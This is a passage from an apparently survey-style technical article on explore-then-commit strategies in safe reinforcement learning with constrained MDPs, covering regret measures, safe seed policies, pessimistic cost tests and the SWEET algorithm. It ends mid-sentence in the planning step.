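# Explore-then-commit strategies in safe reinforcement learning with constraints

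## Constraints, explore-then-commit and the two kinds of regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, tries actions, observes what follows and receives numerical rewards. Over many attempts, it looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the learner may do. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the goal as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints, both in training and in later use.

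An explore-then-commit strategy splits learning into two phases. The learner first gathers information without trying to earn reward. It then chooses the behaviour that looks best in its data and keeps to it. The strategy comes from simpler problems, in which a bad experiment only loses some reward. A robot's experiments can also break things, so a safe version has to keep harm within a limit during exploration, when the learner knows least about the consequences of its actions.

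### Reward, cost and budget

Take a robot that must cross a furnished room to reach a door. Each attempt is an episode of $T$ steps. At step $t$ the robot is in a state $s_t$ (its position and speed), takes an action $a_t$ (a motor command) and ends up in a new state. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action in every state. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, use robot navigation of this sort to explain how reward and cost differ. The reward $r$ could be the negative distance to the destination, and the cost $c$ could be 1 for each collision with an obstacle. Adding up each quantity over an episode and averaging over chance gives two numbers for every policy:

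$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big), \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the problem of making the expected reward as large as possible while the expected cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. There can be several costs, such as collisions, energy and noise, each with its own budget.

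If a designer instead dropped the budget and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every collision, the reward for a fast enough run could outweigh the penalties for any number of collisions. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that a CMDP prevents an agent from scoring highly while behaving harmfully, because it keeps the constraint separate from the reward.

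Because the budget applies to an average, the optimal policy in a CMDP may have to be random, a feature that Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Suppose the robot can go through the middle of the room, for a reward of 10 and an average of three collisions, or along the wall, for a reward of 4 and no collisions. With a budget of one collision, the middle route alone breaks the constraint, while the wall route leaves the budget unused. The best policy takes the middle route with probability one third, for an expected reward of 6 and an expected cost of exactly 1. This policy meets the budget, but the robot still has about three collisions each time it takes the middle route. The usual method of working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action each time can fail under a constraint, but linear programming still finds the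 optimal policy when the problem is fully known.

### What the learner does not know

If the robot's makers knew exactly how it moves, the CMDP would be a matter of computation and nobody would need to explore. In the learning problem they lack this knowledge. The robot moves according to

$$s_{t+1} = f^*(s_t,a_t) + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is random noise and $f^*$, the true dynamics, is unknown. As and colleagues take the reward and cost functions as given, so the robot knows that a collision costs 1. It still cannot calculate $J_r$ or $J_c$ for a policy it has never run, because it cannot tell which states that policy will lead to.

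Only data from the environment can close this gap, and the most useful data come from states the learner cannot yet predict, which are also the states where a collision is hardest to rule out. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a learner that must drive a car to a goal among scattered tyres without knowing how the car handles. They write that "every interaction with the environment is inherently exploratory" because the outcome of any action is uncertain, so the learner cannot postpone exploration.

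Two sorts of uncertainty are at work here. The noise $w_t$ remains however long the robot practises. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about $f^*$ itself, which more data would remove. To measure it, a learner fits a model that gives, after $n$ episodes, a best guess $\mu_n(s,a)$ for the next state and a standard deviation $\sigma_{n,j}(s,a)$ for each coordinate $j$ of that guess. A common summary is the length of the vector of standard deviations:

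$$\|\sigma_n(s,a)\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \sigma_{n,j}(s,a)^2}.$$

It is large where the robot has seldom been and shrinks as data come in.

These error estimates are of use for safety only if they are honest. A model is calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f^*_j(s,a) - \mu_{n,j}(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(s,a)$$

holds for every state, action, coordinate and episode at once. The factor $\beta_n$ sets the width of the error band. Say the model predicts that a command will carry the robot 1 metre, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres and $\beta_n = 2$. Calibration then means that the true average distance lies between 90 and 110 centimetres. A calibrated model need not be accurate, and one that has seen almost nothing can be calibrated by having very wide bands.

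The plausible models are all the dynamics that fit inside the band. Since $f^*$ is one of them, a policy's cost under the worst plausible model is never lower than its true cost. A learner can therefore certify a policy as safe without knowing $f^*$ by checking that this worst-case cost stays within $d$. If the band is too narrow to contain $f^*$, a policy can pass this check and still have a true cost above $d$.

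### Explore-then-commit, from slot machines to policies

Explore-then-commit comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines, called arms, with different and unknown payoffs. In each round, the gambler pulls one arm and sees only its reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) starts with a simple method it calls Explore-first, in which the gambler tries each arm a set number of times, picks the one with the highest average reward, and plays it in all remaining rounds.

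Businesses often use explore-then-commit strategies. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, give the example of a company that shows each of two website layouts to the same number of visitors for a while, then displays the more profitable one for the rest of the month. They break such a strategy into a sampling rule (which arm to try next), a stopping rule (when to end exploration) and a decision rule (which arm to keep). The stopping time may be fixed in advance or depend on the data.

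The name "explore-then-commit" goes back to *Batched Bandit Problems* by Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), who had clinical trials in mind. Trials treat patients in groups, and the results from one group shape the design of the next. If no treatment has clearly won by the last group, their strategy still commits to the one with the best average so far, because no later patients would benefit from further exploration.

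Committing carries the risk of keeping the wrong arm. For two arms whose mean rewards differ by $\Delta$, and whose random variation has a standard deviation of at most 1, Perchet and colleagues bound this risk after $k$ trials, half on each arm, by

$$\Pr(\text{wrong arm}) \le e^{-k\Delta^2/16}.$$

With a difference of 0.5, 300 trials bring the bound below one per cent. With a difference of 0.25 the same assurance takes 1,200. Halving the difference that one wants to detect quadruples the bill, and the same pattern comes back in reinforcement learning. (Garivier and colleagues also prove that in bandits a strict separation of the phases loses reward compared with mixing them.)

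In a CMDP, policies take the place of arms and episodes take the place of pulls. The learner explores for $n^*$ of its $N$ episodes and commits for the rest. The analogy is imperfect. A gambler can try every arm, but a robot has far too many policies to run each one even once, so it learns the dynamics instead. It can then use one episode to learn about many policies, including ones it has never run. Some states may also be hard to reach under any policy, whereas a gambler can pull any arm at will. Finally, the constraint rules out some policies before the learner knows which ones they are. The learner may therefore explore only with policies it can already certify as safe, and part of the purpose of exploring is to certify more of them.

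Researchers use different names for this scheme. ActSafe is an algorithm by As and colleagues for robots and other systems with continuous states and actions. In May 2026, Vignola and colleagues described it as "an explore-then-commit strategy", citing Garivier and colleagues for the term. As and colleagues instead refer to an expansion stage, which enlarges the set of certified policies, and an exploitation stage, which pursues reward. The bandit term fits the theoretical version of ActSafe well. It is slightly too strong for the practical version, which commits to pursuing reward after episode $n^*$ but keeps updating its model and policy.

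### Exploring without a reward

A learner that ignores the reward while it explores needs some other aim. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, gave this setting its standard form. In the exploration phase the learner collects trajectories and sees no rewards. In the planning phase it may no longer touch the environment. Somebody hands it a reward function, and it has to compute a good policy from the stored data alone. The data must be good enough for any reward function that might turn up:

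$$\Pr\big(J_r(\pi^*_r) - J_r(\hat\pi_r) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every reward function } r\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\pi^*_r$ is the best policy for the reward $r$ and $\hat\pi_r$ the one that the learner computes. Their formulation has no safety constraint.

Jin and colleagues' algorithm ignores any state that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, because such a state hardly affects the value of any policy. It must visit all the remaining states. In an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, any reward-free method needs on the order of $S^2AT^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. A learner that has one known reward from the start needs roughly $SAT^2/\varepsilon^2$, because it can neglect states without that reward. The ratio is $S$, so with 1,000 states, reward-free exploration takes on the order of a thousand times as many episodes.

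Counts of this kind are sample complexities. The sample complexity of an algorithm is the number of episodes, or of single observations, that it needs before it can deliver a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, extend the definition to CMDPs. Writing $\hat\pi$ for the delivered policy and $\pi^*$ for the best policy within the budget, they ask how many samples it takes to reach

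$$\Pr\big(J_r(\hat\pi) \ge J_r(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ J_c(\hat\pi) \le d + \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

One of their algorithms samples every pair of state and action equally often, builds a model from the counts and then plans. It needs about $S^2AT^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples, times a constant and a logarithm. The number of constraints appears only inside the logarithm, so a hundred constraints require only slightly more samples than one. Precision has a larger effect, since halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of samples, as in the bandit.

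Reward-free exploration suits constrained problems because a cost is mathematically another reward function, so data that are good enough for every reward are also good enough to estimate every cost. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) builds its method on this observation. The method runs a reward-free exploration phase and then plans repeatedly for different weightings of the objectives, shifting the weights towards whichever constraint the latest policy violates. It outputs a random mixture of the policies from these planning rounds. Each round needs only one fresh episode, so nearly all of the data come from the exploration phase.

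### Simple regret and cumulative regret

Regret measures how much reward a learner misses for want of knowledge. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, distinguish two versions of it, and both carry over to policies. Let $\pi_n$ be the policy that the learner runs in episode $n$, and $\hat\pi$ the one that it finally chooses. The simple regret is the shortfall of the final choice:

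$$\text{simple regret} = J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi).$$

The cumulative regret adds up the shortfalls of everything the learner ran while it was learning:

$$R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_n)\big).$$

An invented example shows how much the two kinds of regret can differ. The best safe policy earns 10 per episode. Learner A explores for four episodes and then commits. Learner B pursues reward from the start and settles on a decent policy that it never improves. Both stay within the cost budget throughout, and each keeps its last policy as its final choice.

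| | Ep. 1 | Ep. 2 | Ep. 3 | Ep. 4 | Ep. 5 | Ep. 6 | Simple regret | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 36 |
| Learner B | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 13 |

Learner A has lower simple regret than learner B but much higher cumulative regret. The comparison of cumulative regret depends on how many episodes are counted. Each further episode adds 2 to B's total and nothing to A's, so by episode 18 B's total is 37 and A's is still 36.

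The right measure depends on who bears the consequences of the experiments. Bubeck and colleagues compare a trial for a severe disease with the testing of a cosmetic cream. The doctors want to cure the patients in the trial, so every inferior treatment counts and cumulative regret is the proper measure. The cream's maker tests several formulas before selling any and cares only about how good the chosen one is. A robot that practises in a closed hall is like the cream test, whereas one that learns as it delivers parcels is closer to the trial.

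A bound on cumulative regret always yields one on simple regret, because a learner that picks one of its past policies at random as its final choice has expected simple regret $R(N)/N$. This value can be far from the simple regret of the learner's actual final policy. For A it is 6, even though A's final policy is perfect. Conversely, small simple regret doesn't guarantee small cumulative regret. Bubeck and colleagues also prove that, for bandits with at least three arms, the smaller the cumulative regret a strategy guarantees, the larger its worst-case simple regret must be. A strategy with low cumulative regret seldom pulls arms that look inferior, so it is slow to correct a wrong estimate of one. This conflict appears in the long run, but with few or moderately many rounds, strategies designed for low cumulative regret can also achieve lower simple regret than other strategies.

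A learner that exceeds the constraint budget may earn more than $\pi^*$. If it earns 14 in an episode where the best safe policy earns 10, its regret for that episode is $-4$, which would offset positive regret from episodes where it earned too little. In their stronger results, Efroni and colleagues therefore count only the positive shortfalls and track violations separately. Wendl and colleagues define $R(N)$ only for a learner that satisfies $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$ in every episode.

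### Safe while exploring, safe at the end

That condition applies to the policies the learner runs during training, whereas the constraint in the CMDP applies to the final policy, so an algorithm can satisfy either one without the other. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues acknowledge that their learner violates constraints while it learns, and they want few samples partly to limit the number of violations. The guarantee of Miryoosefi and Jin likewise covers the final policy and leaves the exploration episodes unconstrained. This is harmless for a robot in simulation. Efroni and colleagues take a middle course in which the learner may exceed the budget, but the total excess grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. Going from 100 episodes to 10,000 then raises the bound on the total excess tenfold and cuts the bound on the average per episode to a tenth, though the total can keep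 growing indefinitely.

Safety during exploration asks for more. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, write it as

$$\Pr\big(J_c(\pi_n) \le d \ \text{ for all } n \le n^*\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability applies to the whole phase, which is far stricter than requiring the same probability for each episode separately. If each episode were independently safe with probability 0.99, a run of 100 episodes would be entirely safe only about 37 per cent of the time.

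The final policy can violate the constraint even if the learner never did so while exploring. During exploration, the learner can stay well within the budget. When it commits, it maximizes reward, and the most rewarding policy often uses the whole budget, so a small error in the model is enough to push the cost over. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues allow a final cost of up to $d + \varepsilon$, while Huang and colleagues allow no excess. In the latter setting, the final policy may even face a different constraint, which the learner is given only after it has finished exploring. For example, a robot that explored under a limit on collisions might have to work under a limit on noise.

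Huang and colleagues point out that a learner with no information about the system cannot stay safe in every exploration episode, because it chooses its first actions without knowing their effects and some of them will turn out to be bad. Whatever its algorithm, the learner has to start with at least one policy already known to be safe.

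## Setting the constraint and the safe starting point

Whether a starting policy is safe depends on the form of the constraint, so the designer has to choose that form first. The designer must also decide whether the constraint applies during exploration or only to the final policy, and what to assume before the first episode.

### Expected cost, step limits and counted violations

The CMDP limits the average total cost of an episode, $J_c(\pi) \le d$. A stricter-sounding alternative limits the cost at every step. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give each state a cost $c(s)$ and treat it as unsafe if that cost exceeds a threshold $\ell$. They admit only policies that never reach an unsafe state:

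$$\Pr\big(c(s_t) > \ell \ \text{ for some step } t\big) = 0.$$

Neither form implies the other. Let the cost be the force with which a robot touches the furniture, in an episode of 20 steps.

| | Cost at each step | Total | Budget of 10 per episode | Limit of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 5 at one step, 0 at the other 19 | 5 | passes | fails |
| Policy B | 0.6 at every step | 12 | fails | passes |

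Suppose policy A makes a robot hit a table hard once, while policy B makes it scrape along a wall the whole way. The step limit is the better constraint if a single blow can break the robot, and the budget is better if the concern is gradual wear.

A budget of zero almost removes the difference, because costs are never negative and a single step with a positive cost would exceed the budget. For a simulated pendulum, As and colleagues use a budget of zero and define the cost as the amount by which the rotation speed exceeds 6. (Their theory assumes Gaussian noise, which gives every policy some tiny chance of exceeding any speed, so no policy could meet a budget of exactly zero under that assumption.) In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot navigation tasks, they allow an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot that meets the constraint may still do a fair number of things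 the designer wants it to avoid.

Under a step limit, the learner has to look ahead. A car 10 metres from a wall that needs 15 metres to stop has touched nothing yet, but no action can save it. Xiong and colleagues find such states by working backwards. They start with the set $U_T$ of unsafe states at the last step and add, at each earlier step, every state with no safe way out:

$$U_t = U_{t+1} \cup \{\, s : \text{every action in } s \text{ may lead into } U_{t+1} \,\}.$$

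A designer who can tolerate some violations during learning may count them instead of forbidding them. The way of counting matters, as Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, show with a small example. Suppose that any positive cost is a violation, and that a learner's cost alternates between $-1$ and $+1$ over 100 episodes. A "soft" count lets the good episodes offset the bad ones and comes to 0, although half of the episodes broke the constraint. A "hard" count adds up only the excesses,

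$$\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \max\big(c(s_{n,t}) - \ell,\ 0\big),$$

and comes to 50.

Xiong and colleagues' algorithm keeps the hard count to roughly $\sqrt{S \times \text{steps taken}}$, where $S$ is the number of states. A learner that ran policy A in every episode would add 4 to the count each time and soon exceed any such bound, but one that ran it only a few times early on could stay within it.

Most explore-then-commit methods with safety guarantees use the expected-cost form of the constraint and require it to hold in every episode. One reason is that a learner can compute an expected cost the same way it computes an expected reward. Another is that step limits are harder to guarantee in complicated systems. Vignola and colleagues leave it to future work to extend their method to step limits while keeping its high-probability guarantees.

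### Methods that protect only the final policy

The reward-free method of Miryoosefi and Jin cannot keep its exploration safe, because the learner observes only states and actions while it explores. It receives the quantities that the constraint limits only afterwards, for the episodes it has recorded, so it cannot tell in advance that a route would exceed the limits. Its exploration rule gives every state-action pair a bonus for novelty and plans towards the largest total bonus, so a corner full of obstacles earns as much as any other unvisited corner. Each later planning round adds an episode with a new policy, which may also exceed the limits.

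Miryoosefi and Jin's method works with any reward-free exploration algorithm, including one for problems with infinitely many states. The resulting policy meets the constraints to within $\varepsilon$. They acknowledge that, because the design is reward-free, the method has no regret guarantee.

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues study two algorithms. The first samples every state-action pair equally often, including the most dangerous ones, and needs a device, such as a simulator, that can put the system into any state on demand. They add a second, online algorithm because some pairs may be unreachable on demand or unsafe to sample often. It updates its model at the start of each episode, then runs the policy that currently looks best.

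Both algorithms are optimistic about the constraint as well as the reward. They build a set of plausible models and search for the policy and model that together give the highest reward within the budget. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues do this because there might be no policy that meets the constraints in the single best-guess model, whereas the set very probably includes the true model, in which some policy does. The drawback is that a policy passes if it meets the budget in just one plausible model. With a budget of 10, a policy with an estimated cost of 12 and an error of up to 3 passes because its true cost could be as low as 9, even though it could also be as high as 15. By the end, the learner has enough data to keep the excess below $\varepsilon$, but the online algorithm may go well over the budget in its early episodes.

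### Why the learner needs prior knowledge

A method that has to be safe from the first episode cannot take this risk, so it needs some prior knowledge. Suppose a robot at a junction must turn left or right. One way leads to a staircase, a fall costs 1, and the budget is 0.1. A policy that turns left with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $p$ if the staircase is on the left and $1-p$ if it is on the right. At least one of these is 0.5 or more for any $p$, so no first policy is safe in both cases, and the robot can find out where the staircase is only by moving.

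Without prior knowledge, a learner can only limit violations. Xiong and colleagues therefore do not require zero violations, and prove that no algorithm can improve on the square-root growth of their bound in the worst case. Wei and colleagues go further and recommend aggressive exploration. Early on, their learner tries actions that look risky so that it can avoid the unsafe ones in the many episodes that follow. This makes sense if early violations are acceptable. Earlier work on step limits avoided violations by making the stronger assumption that the learner is given a safe action in every state, or a network of transitions that are all safe.

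Methods with an expected-cost budget usually assume a safe seed, which is a policy or set of policies that meets the constraint and is available before learning starts. ActSafe starts from a non-empty set of such policies. SWEET, by Huang and colleagues, starts from one baseline policy whose cost is guaranteed to be below the budget by at least a known safety margin $\kappa$. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, starts from a conservative policy that stays within the budget in every model of an initial set. SBSRL, by Vignola and colleagues, starts from a class of models instead of a policy. It assumes that at least one policy is safe, with a margin to spare, in every model of the class, and the algorithm has to find such a policy.

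| Algorithm | What the designer supplies | Where the cost must be within budget | Margin required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | a set of safe policies | in the real system | no |
| SWEET | a baseline policy and its margin $\kappa$ | in the real system | yes |
| SOOPER | a conservative policy and a set of models | in every model of the set | no |
| SBSRL | a class of models | in every model of the class, for at least one policy | yes |

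Different kinds of evidence support these assumptions. Huang and colleagues have in mind controllers that engineers already use, such as the rules by which a telephone company runs its network. Years of operating records can show that such a controller is safe, even if nobody has a good model of the system. A new robot has no such record, but it may have a simulator. If the simulator predicts the next state as $\mu_0(s,a)$ and is wrong by at most $u(s,a)$, the initial set is

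$$\mathcal{F}_0 = \{\, f : |f(s,a) - \mu_0(s,a)| \le u(s,a) \ \text{ for all } s, a \,\}.$$

An engineer can then look for a policy that is safe for every model in this set before the robot moves. Choosing $u$ is difficult. A large value is easy to defend, but it can include so many strange models that no useful policy is safe for all of them. Reducing $u$ leaves more policies to choose from but makes the real robot more likely to fall outside the set.

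If the set of models contains the real system, a policy that is safe in every model is also safe in reality, so it could serve as a seed for ActSafe. The reverse does not hold, because a policy can be safe on the real robot but unsafe in another model in the set. SOOPER's policy must also meet a condition on its cost from every state, since the algorithm may switch to it mid-episode.

Besides a seed, the theories behind ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL assume that the dynamics are smooth and that the designer knows a bound on their complexity. If the dynamics could change arbitrarily from one state to the next, the agent could learn nothing about any other policy from running the seed.

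### The pessimistic cost test

To go beyond its seed, the learner judges new policies pessimistically, by their cost under the worst plausible model. Writing $J_c(\pi, f)$ for the cost that policy $\pi$ would have under the dynamics $f$, and $\mathcal{M}_n$ for the plausible models after $n$ episodes, the test is

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d.$$

Huang and colleagues use a version that is easier to calculate, in which the estimated cost plus a bound on its error must not exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and a policy has an estimated cost of 8. If the error may be as large as 3, the true cost could be 11, so the learner rejects the policy. If more data cuts the possible error to 1.5, the cost is at most 9.5, and the learner accepts it. The policy's true cost hasn't changed and may have been 8 all along, so the test also rejects safe policies until the learner has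 enough data to show they are safe.

A learner that searches thousands of policies for the most rewarding or most informative one tends to find those whose cost it has underestimated, so requiring the estimated cost to be within the budget may not keep it safe. ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, uses a pessimistic estimate instead. On the pendulum and on a cart that must swing up a pole, it incurred no cost over ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on the best-guess model did. Because of this pessimism, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the unsafe methods. Vignola and colleagues found that constraining only the average estimate was also unsafe on both tasks with their own algorithm. On a remote-controlled race car, it again led to collisions with a higher cost, though they ran each version only three times.

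For most continuous systems, nobody can compute the exact maximum over all plausible models. A common substitute is to simulate the policy in the best-guess model and raise the cost of each step wherever the model is uncertain, from $c(s,a)$ to

$$c(s,a) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s,a)\|.$$

Wendl and colleagues derive a value of $\lambda$ that makes the result at least as high as the true worst case:

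$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{k})\,\beta}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the factor by which SOOPER discounts each later step, $k$ is the number of state coordinates, $\beta$ is the width of the error band, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\bar{C}$ is a bound on the costs and on the model's initial variance. With $\bar{C}=1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $k = 4$, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula gives $\lambda = 5{,}940$, so an uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would add about 6 to the estimated cost. A penalty that large would rule out almost everything the learner could try, which may be why As and colleagues tune $\lambda$ in their larger experiments. A tuned $\lambda$ can work well, but the safety proof does not cover it.

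### How the safe start can fail

With a miscalibrated model, the learner might estimate a policy's cost at 8 with an error of at most 1.5 when the real error can reach 3. The policy then passes with a worst-case estimate of 9.5, but its true cost may be 11. The proofs for ActSafe and SBSRL rule this out for Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an error estimate to each prediction, but only if the designer's bound on the complexity of the dynamics is correct. For control from camera images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with several neural networks and measure uncertainty by how much their predictions differ, but networks that learn from the same data can agree and all be wrong.

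A simulator can produce this error if it differs from the real system. In one experiment, As and colleagues trained ActSafe for 300,000 steps in a simulated environment, then changed the motor gear and the floor friction. The algorithm could adapt safely when it used pessimism and an optimiser designed to keep every intermediate policy within the constraint, but it sometimes broke the constraint without them. Pessimism also sometimes limited the reward.

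A seed with no margin causes a different problem. ActSafe's assumption allows a seed whose cost is exactly $d$. If the budget is 10 and the seed costs 10, any remaining error pushes the worst case over the budget. The theoretical algorithm may still run the seed, because the designer has vouched for it. But it cannot certify any neighbouring policy, so the learner stays safe and never improves. Accordingly, ActSafe guarantees a near-optimal policy only among those that the learner can reach from the seed while keeping a slack of $\varepsilon$ below the budget. The problem is worse in the practical version, which has no separate list of trusted policies and must therefore certify the seed as well.

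SWEET avoids this standstill by requiring a positive margin, $\kappa > 0$. Its bound on the number of exploration episodes contains a term proportional to $1/\kappa^2$, so halving the baseline's margin quadruples that term. The margin also determines when the learner may leave the baseline.

The guarantee may also not cover the starting point. A neural network with random weights cannot reliably tell what is safe, and the camera experiments include no seed policy to make up for that. As and colleagues therefore begin those experiments with a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which they do not penalise unsafe behaviour. At 1,000 steps per episode, this is 200 episodes, or 4 per cent of the 5 million steps in a run. They give the rival algorithms the same warm-up for a fair comparison and require safety only afterwards. They argue that the warm-up resembles supervised practice in a controlled place.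 For a physical robot, somebody would have to provide that supervision or obtain the data in another way, as Vignola and colleagues did for their race car by starting with recordings of real drives.

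## Exploring safely with finitely many states

When there are finitely many states and actions, a learner can count how often it has tried each action in each state. It can use these counts to bound the error in its estimate of any policy's cost, which lets it certify new policies without a simulator or an assumption of smooth dynamics. Huang and colleagues' SWEET algorithm works this way.

### An earlier approach: keeping a way home

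A decade earlier, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, defined safety without a cost budget. A rover that drives into a steep crater cannot get back out, but most exploration methods of the time assumed that a learner could get from any state to any other and so undo any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call a policy safe at level 0.98 if a rover recalled at a random moment could get home with probability at least 0.98, given the learner's beliefs about the terrain.

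They prove that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can compute. It first finds the best route home from every state, then solves a constrained problem to find the most informative route outward.

They tested it with a simulated rover on a 2 km by 1 km map of Mars. An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater and reduced uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units of entropy. The safe explorer reduced it by 7,680 units at level 0.98 and 35,975 at level 0.70, so the safety constraint improved exploration in this test. A version that applied the constraint only to the average estimate of the terrain did as badly as the ordinary explorer.

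SWEET has a bound on how much exploration the learner needs before it can plan well for every reward, which Moldovan and Abbeel do not provide. SWEET's episodes all start from the same state, so the learner does not need a way back to that state.

### How SWEET explores

Huang and colleagues scale rewards and costs so that neither can total more than 1 in an episode. If the budget is $d = 0.5$ and the baseline policy $\pi_0$ has a cost of 0.3, the margin is $\kappa = 0.2$.

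The learner runs one policy per episode, starting with the baseline. For each step $t$ it counts its visits to every state-action pair, $N_t(s,a)$, and how many of them led to each next state, $N_t(s,a,s')$. The estimated transition probability is the ratio

$$\hat P_t(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N_t(s,a,s')}{N_t(s,a)}.$$

A pair with fewer than two visits gets the value $1/S$ for every next state. The counts are separate for each step because the dynamics may change during an episode.

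The learner next works out how wrong this model could be about each policy. It gives every pair a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits,

$$b_t(s,a) = \frac{\beta_0 T}{N_t(s,a)},$$

where $\beta_0$ grows in proportion to $S$, apart from logarithms. It then adds up the bonuses that a policy $\pi$ would collect in the estimated model. It works backwards from the last step and cuts the running total to 1 whenever it is larger:

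$$\bar V_t(s) = \min\Big\{1,\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big(b_t(s,a) + \big(1+\tfrac1T\big)\sum_{s'} \hat P_t(s' \mid s,a)\,\bar V_{t+1}(s')\Big)\Big\}.$$

The error function is $U(\pi) = 4\sqrt{\bar V_1(s_1)}$, where $s_1$ is the starting state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, simultaneously for all policies $\pi$, the estimated total of any reward or cost differs from the true total by at most $U(\pi)$.

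Bonuses in reinforcement learning usually shrink like $1/\sqrt{N}$, as statistical errors do. The faster $1/N$ rate comes from *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020), which showed that it gives better bounds for long episodes when there is no reward to observe. The square root in $U$ restores the usual $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate.

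**Running only the baseline.** Before the first episode $U$ is 4, which is useless as a bound on a cost between 0 and 1. At this stage the pessimistic cost test would reject every policy, the baseline included. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the same difficulty: it warns that a pessimistic constraint may leave no policy to choose from early on. SWEET therefore keeps running the baseline until

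$$\hat J_c(\pi_0) + U(\pi_0) < d - \frac{\kappa}{2},$$

where $\hat J_c$ is the cost in the estimated model. In the example the sum has to fall below 0.4. The estimate exceeds the true cost of 0.3 by at most $U(\pi_0)$, so the sum is at most $0.3 + 2U(\pi_0)$, and the wait ends at the latest when $U(\pi_0)$ drops below 0.05, or $\kappa/4$ in general.

The rule works only because the designer knows $\kappa$. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) lists such a known margin among the "subtle but crucial assumptions" that methods with no violations generally rely on.

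**Choosing the most uncertain certified policy.** Once the baseline has passed, the learner may run any policy with $\hat J_c(\pi) + U(\pi) \le d$. It picks the one with the largest $U$. Suppose it is comparing three routes through a room:

| Policy | Estimated cost | Error $U$ | Sum | Within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | yes |
| Past the shelf | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | yes |
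| Behind the desk | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 | no |

The learner takes the route past the shelf, and the new data lower the error for that route and for any other route that shares some of its states. The learner can also consider random policies. If it took the route behind the desk half of the time and the baseline otherwise, and if the error of this mixture were the average of the two errors, the sum would be exactly 0.5. The mixture would then pass with an error of 0.225, and the learner would try it once the route past the shelf had become familiar.

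The set of certified policies can be non-convex, so finding the most uncertain policy in it may take a lot of computation. SWEET's guarantees bound the number of episodes, but not the computing time.

**Stopping.** Exploration ends when the baseline has passed its test and the most uncertain certified policy has an error of at most a threshold $\theta$. The data thus determine $n^*$. The threshold is

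$$\theta = \frac{\Delta\,\eta}{2}, \qquad \eta = \min\Big\{\frac{\varepsilon\,\Delta_{\min}}{5},\ \frac{\kappa}{16}\Big\}.$$

(The original formula for $\eta$ lists three more terms, but they are never the smallest.) The margin $\Delta$ is the gap between the exploration budget and the lowest cost of any policy, so it is at least as large as $\kappa$. The margin $\Delta_{\min}$ is a lower bound on this gap for every constraint that may arise in exploration or planning.

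The learner cannot compute $\Delta$ because the dynamics are unknown. A designer can safely use $\kappa$ instead, but the threshold is then stricter and more episodes are needed. Using $\Delta_{\min}$ requires a guarantee in advance that later constraints will not be too tight.

**Planning.** The learner now receives a reward $r'$ and a constraint with cost $c'$ and budget $d'$, all of which may be new. It chooses

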